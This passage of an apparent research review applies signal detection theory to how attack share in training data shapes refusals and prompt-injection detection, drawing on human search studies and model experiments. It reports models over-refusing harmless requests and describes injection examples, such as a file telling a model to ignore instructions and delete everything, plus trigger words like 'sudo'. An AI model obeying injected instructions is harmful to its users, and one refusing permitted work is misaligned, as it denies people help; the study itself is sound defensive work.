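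Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

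#### The same mammograms in clinic and laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers in laboratories, but *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing the added cases. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

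The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with so few cases.

These rates correspond to a d' of about 1.4 and a criterion of +0.16 in the clinic, and a d' of 1.8 and a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, readers who caught 88% of the cancers would also have flagged about 42% of the healthy cases. The laboratory readers flagged far fewer, so they may also have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, perhaps because they searched more thoroughly.

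The criterion changed by 0.44, which is small compared with the shift the threshold formula gives. For readers this sensitive, that shift would be about 3 if prevalence fell from 50% to 1% and misses and false alarms stayed as serious as before.

The consequences of errors probably differed between the clinic and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about an experiment. But a false alarm in the laboratory sends nobody for further tests, which could lower radiologists' criterion there even if expectations had no effect.

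### Bursts of common targets

The closest human parallel to attack-heavy training was an attempt to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies on people searching for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Bursts of searches in which weapons were common reduced misses, but forcing people to search for longer or having two people search the same images did not.

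In the procedure Chen and Howe describe, people first practised on 300 images, half of which contained a target. They then judged 1,000 images, only 2% of which contained a target, and nobody told them whether they were right. At ten points in this stretch, the researchers inserted a burst of 40 images, half with a target, and gave feedback on them.

When the bursts were included, people no longer missed a larger share of the targets in the low-prevalence images than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms than people normally do at low prevalence, while d', a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. They had carried a low criterion from the bursts into a task where targets were rare, so they still reported targets on weak evidence.

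About 220 of the 1,400 images (16%) contained a target, counting the bursts but not the practice. Yet people did about as well on the 2% images as on the 50% images, which suggests that they based their expectations on the images with feedback and gave the rest little weight. Caruso and colleagues also interpret the experiment this way. A language model is in a similar position, because it learns from examples with right answers and then works on inputs without them.

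Wolfe and colleagues lowered the criterion on purpose, because a missed weapon is far worse than a needless bag search. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system required in many countries that inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. The system is meant to train and monitor screeners, but it also makes threats more common on the screen than in the luggage.

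Two later studies used bursts with professionals, one with cytologists, who look for signs of cervical cancer in cell samples, and the other with baggage screeners. Chen and Howe report that the bursts lowered the criterion in both groups, including in the low-prevalence trials afterward. Unlike in the 2007 experiment, d' also rose.

#### Feedback or frequency

The bursts combined common targets with feedback, so the 2007 experiment can't separate their effects. Wolfe separated them in 2022 with a phone app on which people judged whether a skin lesion was a melanoma (a cancer) or a harmless mole. The 803 participants ranged from novices to doctors. Each block had 80 images, 20% or 50% of them melanomas, and people received feedback on every image or on none. Wolfe then looked at how each block affected the next one.

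People had a lower criterion in the block after a 50% block with feedback, and a higher one after a 20% block with feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block at either prevalence. The shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but targets at 20% prevalence are not very rare. Sensitivity hardly changed.

The studies differ on how long such effects last. Chen and Howe say that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. In Wolfe's data, the effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it did not fade even when a day or more passed between blocks. Wolfe writes that it "seems more like education than adaptation" and suggests that the prevalence used in training could have long-term effects on people who get little feedback afterwards. This would be the human version of absorbed prevalence, but Wolfe presents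 it only as a possibility. Both blocks in his study used the same task and the same kind of image, and he did not test whether the effect would carry over from training to real work.

It's also unclear whether people use the feedback to form a belief about how common targets are or simply react to their mistakes. Wolfe leans towards the second account, in which people see which errors they are making and shift their criterion to make fewer of the kind that seems too frequent. In a study that Wolfe cites, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed targets. People then missed fewer targets, although the real prevalence had not changed, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, add that false alarms rose. So a lower criterion after training doesn't prove that people have an inflated estimate of prevalence,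 just as it doesn't prove this of an agent that reinforcement training has punished for misses.

#### Similar and dissimilar targets

People don't apply a learned target rate to everything they see. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, mixed two search tasks. Targets appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of trials in one task and always in 50% of trials in the other. Target prevalence in the first task affected performance in the second only when the items in the two tasks looked the same.

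The 2007 work by Wolfe and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When people were looking for any tool, frequently showing them one kind helped them find another kind that was rare. But showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. This fits the version of absorbed prevalence in which a model learns a separate attack rate for each recognisable context, such as emails from strangers.

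People may lower their criterion for reporting a target even when they know that targets have been added, if the added targets look like the real ones. Chen and Howe had people search for a faint letter T that appeared in 4% of the test images, then added enough extra targets to raise the overall prevalence to 44%. People's criterion fell even though they were told about the additions and the reason for them. This was reasonable, because the extra targets looked identical to the real ones, so people could not keep a separate criterion for each. In a second experiment, with shapes more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose while sensitivity stayed about the same.

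### When rare targets lower the criterion

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported an apparently opposite effect. They showed people dots whose colours ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each dot was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when threatening faces became rarer among neutral ones and when unethical proposals became rarer among proposals for scientific studies. It happened even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist. They called the effect *prevalence-induced concept change*.

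If models behaved this way, they would also raise too many false alarms when attacks became rare, but the cause would be the rarity itself rather than training on data where attacks were common. They would become more suspicious, and raise more false alarms, the longer they went without seeing an attack.

Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari and Wolfe, suspected that feedback explained the difference, because Levari's participants had received none. They tested 60 people online and analysed data from 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. Half of the first 200 dots in each set came from the blue half of the range, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning. After the drop, people became less likely to call a dot of any given shade blue when they had feedback, and more likely when they did not. Both times, d' stayed about the same and the criterion moved.

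Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track their own answers when they get no feedback, and their errors when they do. Without feedback, someone who has started to answer "not blue" most of the time may suspect that they have become too strict and relax. With feedback, the same person sees that most of their errors are now false alarms and becomes stricter.

The order of the conditions also mattered. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who started without feedback widened the category when rounded shapes became rare, but those who started with feedback did not widen it after the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the high criterion from the last feedback trials, where rounded shapes were rare. In the burst experiment, feedback on common targets had the opposite effect and left people with a low criterion.

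Concept change has been harder to find in realistic tasks. Wolfe's skin-lesion study found only a weak and statistically unreliable shift toward it without feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Caruso and colleagues tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. They report that both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous at low prevalence when they got feedback, but neither shifted significantly without it. In their meta-analysis, the usual rise in the criterion at low prevalence was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback on every trial.

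### From people to models

The burst and skin-lesion experiments make absorbed prevalence more plausible, because they show that a detector can learn a low criterion from cases with known answers and keep using it when the answers are not known. But they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a model. The radiologists' criterion moved about a seventh as far as the formula justifies, while a network might absorb the whole difference in prevalence or almost none of it.

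People can also learn about prevalence from instructions, as a model might from warnings in its system prompt. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations from experience and expectations from instructions affect search differently. If the same is true of models, we may learn little about the effects of attack-heavy training by adding warnings to a prompt.

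People miss rare targets partly for reasons that have no clear counterpart in a language model. A model doesn't get tired or daydream, and it processes all of its input text instead of giving up partway through. The high miss rates at low prevalence therefore overstate the effect of a change of criterion alone. The experiments also don't help to explain invented attacks, because a person who raised a false alarm always had a real image, dot or clock face to misjudge.

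The type of task may matter too. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) found that the rate of targets did not affect false alarms when people watched a continuous display and didn't have to give a verdict on each trial. It suggests that people guess "present" from past experience mainly when they have to decide about each case, as a filter that labels every tool output does. An agent that reads many pages and mentions an attack only if it notices one is more like the person watching a continuous display, so the proportion of attacks in its training data might affect it less.

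People and models differ most after training. A person who gets feedback in a new setting can adjust within a few dozen trials. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so any excess suspicion in them remains until the developer retrains it, though text in a conversation can still change the model's behavior there. Feedback is also scarce in real screening work. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that if anyone knew the right answer in each case, there would be no need for a human screener. The same is true of a filter that looks for prompt injections in email.

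Concept change is also an unlikely explanation for false alarms in deployed models, because their weights are fixed. Lyu and colleagues propose that people relax their criterion because they notice how rarely they have been saying "yes". A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no record of how rarely it has refused, though an agent with a long session or a memory might. The effect could still reach models through the people who label training data. If harmful requests became rarer in the material they reviewed and nobody checked their answers, they might start to label borderline requests as harmful, and a model trained on those labels would learn the wider category. None of these experiments tested people who label training data.

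## Experiments that change the share of harmful examples in training

If models absorb the prevalence of attacks from their training data, a larger share of attacks should raise the false alarm rate, even on inputs with nothing alarming in them. Researchers can test this by training small language models on several mixtures of data and comparing them. Since 2023 several teams have varied the mixture, mostly to find a good one for training rather than to test this prediction.

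It is hard to change the share of harmful examples without changing something else. To double the share of attacks in training data with 1,000 attacks and 9,000 harmless examples, a researcher has to add attacks or remove harmless examples. Adding attacks also gives the model more practice and more variety, while removing harmless examples gives it less practice at being helpful. A cleaner method would keep the examples and the amount of training the same, and change only how much each example counts in the training loss. Meta and the academic groups that followed it changed the number of examples instead.

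### Adding safety data to a fixed set of helpful examples

Meta ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, while developing Llama 2. It trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpful examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety data therefore made up at most about a tenth of the mixture. As the share of safety data grew, a separate scoring model rated the replies to risky prompts as much safer, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

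Meta also counted false refusals on two sets of harmless prompts, and more safety data raised the rate on both. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about one in 2,000 ordinary requests. It refused a far larger share of 210 borderline prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked like attacks, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". When Meta asked what "sex in a pan" (a dessert) tastes like, the version with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan. The version with none was also wrong, describing a spicy Thai dish.

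A lower criterion would produce this pattern, because it mostly affects inputs that were already close to the threshold. Absorbed prevalence also predicts the small rise on ordinary requests. But Meta increased the amount of safety data along with its share, so the model also saw more alarming words followed by refusals. We can't calculate d' and c from the experiment, because Meta measured safety with average scores rather than the share of attacks refused.

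Later that year, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, making up 0.5% to 9% of the total. The safety prompts came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and most of the new replies paired with them were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples was enough to make the models' replies substantially less harmful. With 2,000, however, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo, from an early version of XSTest, though it still answered general instructions.

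The overall share of attacks is far too small to explain this. If a detector weighs both errors equally and learns that attacks make up one input in eleven, its best threshold is

x\* = d'/2 + ln(10)/d'

Whatever the value of d', the threshold is never below √(2 ln 10), or about 2.15. A detector with a threshold of 2.15 flags 1.6% of harmless inputs, so the overall share of harmful examples can explain a false alarm rate of at most 1.6% on harmless inputs like those in training. The XSTest questions must have differed from the harmless training examples, or the model must have learned a much higher attack rate for prompts with alarming words. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few examples resembling XSTest, which would fit either explanation.

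They also trained some models on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, although the proportion of safety data was the same. A team that adds more varied attacks may therefore raise the hit rate for reasons unrelated to prevalence. As in Meta's experiment, the harm measure was an average score, so d' and c cannot be calculated.

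### Adding harmless examples to a fixed set of attacks

Zong and colleagues did the reverse with VLGuard, their safety dataset for models that take images. They kept the safety data fixed and added harmless examples, then tested the models on all 450 XSTest questions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases. Because they reported refusals of both harmful and harmless questions, d' and c can be calculated for a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters:

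| Training data | Attack share | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No VLGuard | – | 73.5% | 8.8% | 2.0 | +0.36 |
| VLGuard alone | 66% | 100% | 58.4% | 2.6 | −1.51 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 of LLaVA's own examples | 25% | 94.0% | 19.2% | 2.4 | −0.34 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 25% | 91.5% | 18.9% | 2.3 | −0.25 |
| VLGuard mixed into LLaVA's full training data | about 0.3% | 96.0% | 17.6% | 2.7 | −0.41 |

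(The model trained on VLGuard alone refused all 200 harmful questions, so the calculation assumes half a miss.)

Adding 5,000 of LLaVA's own examples to VLGuard raised the criterion by about 1.2 and hardly changed sensitivity. Hits and false alarms both fell, as expected when attacks become rarer in training. The formula predicts a smaller shift of about 0.7 when the attack share drops from 66% to 25%. But the measured shift is uncertain because it depends on a hit rate at its ceiling. If the model trained on VLGuard alone had answered two of the harmful questions, the shift would have been about 0.9.

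The text-only examples came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and were not selected to resemble the questions in XSTest. They still cut the false alarm rate from 58% to 19%. If shortcut cues alone were causing the false alarms, such examples should have had little effect, so the result favours absorbed prevalence.

But the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with absorbed prevalence, at least if the overall share of attacks is what counts. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA's full training data reduced that share from 25% to about 0.3%, which should have raised the criterion by almost 2, but the criterion barely moved. In the same comparison, a larger LLaVA model refused 16% of harmless questions with the diluted mixture, down from 23%, and MiniGPT-v2 refused 16%, down from 19%. Both models also refused slightly more of the harmful questions, so their criterion didn't rise either.

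The two training procedures differed in more than the share of harmful examples, since one added VLGuard after the main training and the other during it. The model may also have learned separately how often alarming requests are attacks, and many ordinary questions about pictures would not change that estimate. But then it's unclear why 5,000 ordinary Alpaca examples helped so much. Forgetting explains both results more simply. LLaVA already answered 91% of the harmless questions before any VLGuard training, and training on VLGuard alone may have partly overwritten this habit. A few thousand harmless examples could be enough to preserve it, and hundreds of thousands more would then make little difference.

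Small differences between the rows may also be noise. When Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA without the harmful material they had found in its original data, refusals of harmless questions rose from 9% to 17% with one training method and stayed at 12% with another.

In a further test, they kept 5,000 helpful examples fixed and varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples. More safety data made the model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), but it still answered most of the harmless XSTest questions. Bianchi and colleagues had seen false refusals rise with a similar increase in safety data. One possible reason for the difference is that a third of VLGuard's pairs are harmless and each of these shares its image with a harmful request, so a model has to read the request to respond correctly to both.

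*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tuned its mixture of training data, which combined adversarial prompts, borderline prompts that resemble them but deserve a helpful answer, and ordinary helpful examples. Meta trained models on many different mixtures and compared how often each model broke the safety rules and how often it refused harmless requests. It used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas.

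Meta also found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to be about as safe. Detection theory can explain this if the smaller model is worse at telling attacks from harmless requests. It could then match the larger model's hit rate only by lowering its criterion, which would make it refuse more harmless requests. However, the tuning doesn't show whether prevalence was responsible, because borderline examples make attacks rarer in the mixture and also teach the model to recognize harmless requests that resemble attacks.

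### The Manacá scan

The most systematic test of the share of harmful examples used a much smaller model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The safety mixture combined refusals of harmful requests, helpful replies to harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse, and general data unrelated to safety.

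They found the problem by accident. For one version, they increased the number of harmful requests used as starting points from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples, but kept only 200 general examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%. The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts, but it also refused 17 of 34 harmless ones, nearly twice as many as before. Because the harmful examples had also become more numerous and more varied, this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of their share.

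The next version is more informative because only the general data changed, growing from 200 to 1,700 examples, while the 1,539 refusals and 145 helpful replies stayed the same. Over-refusal fell to 8 of the 34 harmless prompts, and refusals of harmful prompts fell to 14 of 16. Hits and false alarms both fell, as they would with a higher criterion.

Menezes and colleagues then trained six models, varying the share of general data in the mixture from 10% to 60% while keeping the number of refusals at 1,539 and helpful replies at 280.

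| General data | Refusal examples (approximate share) | Harmful prompts refused, of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 (100%) | 11 (32.4%) |
| 20% | 68% | 16 (100%) | between 5 and 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 (100%) | 5 (14.7%) |
| 40% | 51% | 15 (93.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 42% | 14 (87.5%) | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 34% | 15 (93.8%) | 4 (11.8%) |

(The count at 30% follows from the combined score that Menezes and colleagues give for that model. The count at 20% must lie between its neighbours, because over-refusal fell at every step up to 50%.)

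Chance in the choice of prompts would not easily produce a drop from eleven false refusals to two, and the direction of the drop fits absorbed prevalence. The rise at 60% general data does not fit, since attacks were rarest there. It was only two refusals, but Menezes and colleagues don't dismiss it as noise because it appeared among both the plainly harmless prompts and the sensitive but legitimate ones. They place the best trade-off between 40% and 50% general data and recommend 40%, but call the result exploratory. They trained only one model at each setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

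The paper describes the share of general data as the only variable, but the amount of training changed too. The number of refusal examples was fixed, so a mixture with 10% general data has about 2,000 examples and one with 60% has about 4,500. Each model went through its mixture three times, so the model with 60% general data had more than twice as much training as the one with 10%, and all of the extra examples were ordinary. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a lower expectation of attacks from the effect of more practice at answering normally.

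The tests are also too small to give a useful estimate of the criterion, c. With only 16 harmful prompts, one changed answer can move c by about 0.2. Menezes and colleagues also don't report how many of the 34 harmless prompts the model refused before any safety training. This baseline matters because some refusals have nothing to do with recognising attacks. Tucano-2b4, another Portuguese model that they tested on larger sets, refused 14.7% of harmful prompts and 21.2% of harmless ones.

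For the released version, they kept general data at about 48% and raised the number of helpful replies from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples of how to help someone in a crisis. The model wrongly refused 4 harmless prompts, down from 8 in the previous version, and correctly refused one more harmful prompt. If this improvement is real, it reflects better sensitivity to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, because a higher criterion for refusing would not have made the model refuse more harmful prompts. On larger tests, the released model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

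The project also shows that a model can learn its training data without changing its behaviour. Before settling on example refusals, the team tried preference training on pairs of replies, one a refusal and the other harmful. In one attempt, the model came to favour the refusal in almost every training pair, but when it wrote its own replies, it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. This casts doubt on the premise that models absorb the attack rate in their training data and act on it for some kinds of training, at least when the dataset is small.

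### Different results from the same share

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that safety datasets making up the same share of the training mixture had very different effects, which would not be expected if the share of attacks set the criterion. They trained three models on seven tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without safety data, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded 20% of the time on average across the tasks. Adding random examples from the Aegis dataset cut this to 7.5%, while adding random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59%.

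The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. In one, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the supposedly safe reply starts to help. This fits the detection-theory account of training, because harmful requests with helpful replies lower the share of refusals among similar examples, even though they increase the number of harmful requests in the data. When Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of safety data but selected BeaverTails examples whose replies refused more clearly than the model already did, attacks succeeded only 13.7% of the time.

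Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data in training on school mathematics problems. In general, the safer models refused more harmless XSTest questions, so hits and false alarms rose together. But more safety data didn't always make a model safer. Adding more randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails made attacks more successful. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced successful attacks, but in some cases a larger amount let more of them through. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to the few kinds of harm in the sample. Absorbed prevalence doesn't explain the Aegis result, since it implies that a model trained on a higher share of attacks should miss fewer of them. The paper shows the results for different proportions in graphs without stated rates, which allow only rough estimates of d' and c.

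The difficulty of the attacks also mattered. Zhang and colleagues compared training on harmful prompts that a model already refused with training on ones it had answered. The target reply was the same one-sentence refusal in both cases, but training on the prompts the model had answered protected it better. The result is relevant to models like OpenAI's browser agent, whose training prioritizes attacks that still succeed. The comparison did not measure false alarms, so the harder examples could have made the models either better at telling attacks from harmless prompts or just more suspicious.

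The wording of the refusals can matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 256 to 2,048 safety examples. When the training replies simply stated a refusal, the model answered 48% of the harmless XSTest questions after 256 examples, 32% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. When the replies gave only the reason a request was harmful, without saying that the model refused, it answered 71% after 256 examples, 75% after 512 and 71% after 1,024.

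With 1,024 safety examples, the model trained on replies that gave reasons still refused 97% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, compared with 99% for the model trained on plain refusals. If the only difference had been a higher criterion for refusing, the hit rate would have fallen to about 86%. That estimate treats AdvBench and XSTest as one test, and it is rough because the hit rates are so close to 100%. Explaining what is wrong with a request may teach the model more about the request itself, while a stock refusal is an easy reply to overuse. Whatever the explanation, the number of safety examples did not determine the false alarm rate.

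*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples to 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies, so attacks made up between 50% and 17% of the data. More general data preserved more of the models' general abilities but made them less safe. This is consistent with models missing more attacks when they expect fewer. But without false alarm rates, we can't tell whether the models' criterion for treating a prompt as an attack rose or they became worse at recognising attacks.

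The researchers also trained models on the jailbreak data alone. Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, then fell from 54% to 9%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the model was often failing to give a usable answer. Mou and colleagues read the replies of models trained this way and found that the models frequently refused harmless instructions. If every training example calls for a refusal, a model does best in training by refusing everything. This may explain the refusals better than a reaction to alarming words, which exam questions rarely contain.

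Adding 12,000 general examples raised the exam score to 63%, but attacks from one jailbreak test then succeeded 15% of the time, almost as often as before any safety training (18%). With preference training on a similar mixture, those attacks succeeded 21% of the time, slightly more often than before any safety training.

Some models trained only on attacks kept their ability to answer, however. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored 67% on the exam, down from 70%. Llama 3.1 also kept its score almost unchanged, at 53%, when the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Attacks on that version succeeded less than 1% of the time. All of these models were trained only on attacks, so the share of attacks alone can't have determined how often they refused. The original model and the way training changes it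 must matter too.

LoRA does not always prevent false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues and Menezes and colleagues both used it, and their models still refused many harmless requests. Mou and colleagues tested their LoRA models' general ability with exams, mathematics, programming and conversation, but did not report how often the models refused harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The models could have kept their scores on those tests while refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process.

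## Tests of which words, positions and sources set off defence-trained models

Diagnostic tests examine what a finished model has learned from its training data, which experiments on training mixtures leave open. Researchers give the model harmless inputs and vary one feature, such as a word, the position of a question in the prompt or the source of a page. If false alarms jump when the feature appears, the model has probably learned to associate it with attacks. By the formula for attack rates within a context, this could happen if most training examples with the feature were attacks, even if attacks were rare overall.

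### How StruQ and SecAlign build their data

Many of these tests use models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection. Both divide a prompt into a trusted part, which holds the user's instruction, and an untrusted part, which holds data such as a document or a tool's output. StruQ marks the parts with reserved delimiters and fine-tunes the model to give the trusted part priority. SecAlign adds preference training on pairs of replies, one safe and one that obeys an injected instruction.

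Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report that StruQ uses 50,000 pairs of harmless and attacked prompts for training, and SecAlign uses 30,000 preference examples. In their example for SecAlign, a user asks about the contents of a file that includes a command to ignore the model's instructions and delete everything. In the preferred reply, the model declines to follow instructions from a file and adds that they look adversarial. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, say SecAlign aims to make models treat instructions in the data as content rather than commands. Training on replies like Li and Zhao's example would teach a model to announce attacks, while training towards the goal in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* would teach it to ignore them without comment.

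These attacks place a second instruction in the untrusted part of the prompt. Ordinary documents seldom contain instructions addressed to a model. Unless developers add harmless examples that do, nearly every training prompt with an instruction in that part will be an attack, whatever the share of attacks in the whole training set. Li and Zhao assert this, and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* makes a similar claim about text that comes late in a prompt. Neither paper counts the examples, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how the trained models handle a harmless second task.

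### A harmless second question

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* put two multiple-choice questions from the same exam into one prompt and asked for an answer to each. The table shows how often the reply contained no identifiable answer when the questions came from the MMLU exam.

| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
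| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The rise from 4% to 90% for Llama-3 with StruQ may overstate the effect of the defence because, according to the paper's appendix, the undefended models received each question on its own. Comparing the two positions within each defended model is safer, and the gap there is still very large. A further test put five questions in each prompt. The undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

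For Llama-3, the second question was in the slot for untrusted data. A model trained to ignore instructions in that slot should leave the question unanswered, so doing so is hardly a false alarm. Mistral's prompt had no such slot, and both questions were in the user's own instruction. The defended Mistral models still left most of the second questions unanswered, so they had learned something broader than "ignore instructions in the data".

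The models may have learned to distrust whatever comes later, which is how the researchers interpret the result. They may also have learned to do one task and stop, because each prompt in such training data has one legitimate task, whether or not it contains an attack, and so gives them no practice at answering two. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts any reply without a recognisable answer as a refusal. The one reply printed in the paper does contain a refusal. Counting how many replies mention an attack or decline to answer, and how many simply end, would show how much suspicion was involved.

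The same paper also tested whether defended models do badly on topics missing from their defence training, such as science and mathematics. With StruQ, for example, Mistral's average accuracy over three exams fell from 23% to 12%. The researchers say they used single questions, but five of their six averages match those from the two-question test almost exactly, so the drop seems to include all the unanswered second questions. The first questions are a better guide, since they cover the same unfamiliar topics. Llama-3 got 68% of the first MMLU questions right without a defence, 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. Mistral fell from 46% to about 30% with either defence. Unfamiliar topics may lower accuracy somewhat, but far less than a question's position does.

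### Attack words in harmless text

Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu built NotInject in 2024 to test whether filters react to single words. Its harmless prompts contain one, two or three words that are common in injections, with 113 prompts for each number. The researchers who studied surface heuristics ran five filters on the three-word prompts, then removed the trigger words and ran the filters again.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Same prompts without the trigger words |
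|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the clearest comparison because their prompts differ only in the trigger words. These words raise ProtectAI's false alarm rate by 30 percentage points but LakeraGuard's by only 11. LakeraGuard flags almost half of the prompts even without the trigger words, so something else in them must also trigger it. FMOPS and Deepset, which were trained on the same small public dataset, flag most harmless text of any kind.

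The researchers planned a control using random technical terms of similar length in place of trigger words such as "sudo" or "override". They report that the control terms did not raise refusals but give no figures. They also write that one trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points in both filters and fine-tuned models, but their results show a rise that large only for ProtectAI and LakeraGuard, on prompts with three trigger words. When they asked the language models whether each NotInject prompt was an injection, the undefended Llama-3 wrongly said yes to 8 of 113, the StruQ version to 14 and the SecAlign version to 18. For Mistral the counts were 3, 17 and 0. Attack words therefore affected the fine-tuned models much less than position did, although the researchers asked only for a verdict and didn't check whether the models would refuse the prompts in use.

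A word's position can also matter. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed prompts to several filter models a little at a time and tracked the estimated probability that each prompt was unsafe. In their examples, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the decision, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse it.

NotInject's prompts are artificial, so they may not show how filters treat what people really write. Shire and Kim tested their trained detectors on 872 more realistic harmless prompts from public collections. At the usual threshold, the detectors flagged between 31% and 46% of them. One flagged prompt asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. The strongest detector flagged 59% of prompts built around commands such as "act as" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the rest.

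A simple list of attack phrases, with no training, caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of a larger set of harmless security-related prompts. People who write about attacks use these phrases, and real attackers often avoid them, so a detector that relies on vocabulary misses attacks and flags harmless text.

When the trained detectors were wrong, their scores were usually confident. On that larger set, the strongest detector gave 63% of the prompts an attack probability of 0.1 or less and 32% a probability of 0.9 or more. Confident errors don't by themselves rule out a badly placed threshold, although Shire and Kim argue that they do. Attacks made up 53% of their training data, and correcting for a real rate of one in 1,000 would turn a score of 0.9 into a probability of less than 1%. Their better evidence is that every threshold they tried on the public prompts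 failed, as described earlier.

Sensitivity (d'), which measures how well a detector tells attacks from harmless prompts, is clearly lower when the harmless prompts are security-related. When the strongest detector flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, it catches 98.4% of attacks, a d' of 4.5. If it catches about as many attacks while flagging 31% of the public security-related prompts, its d' for those prompts is only about 2.6.

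### Sources and roles

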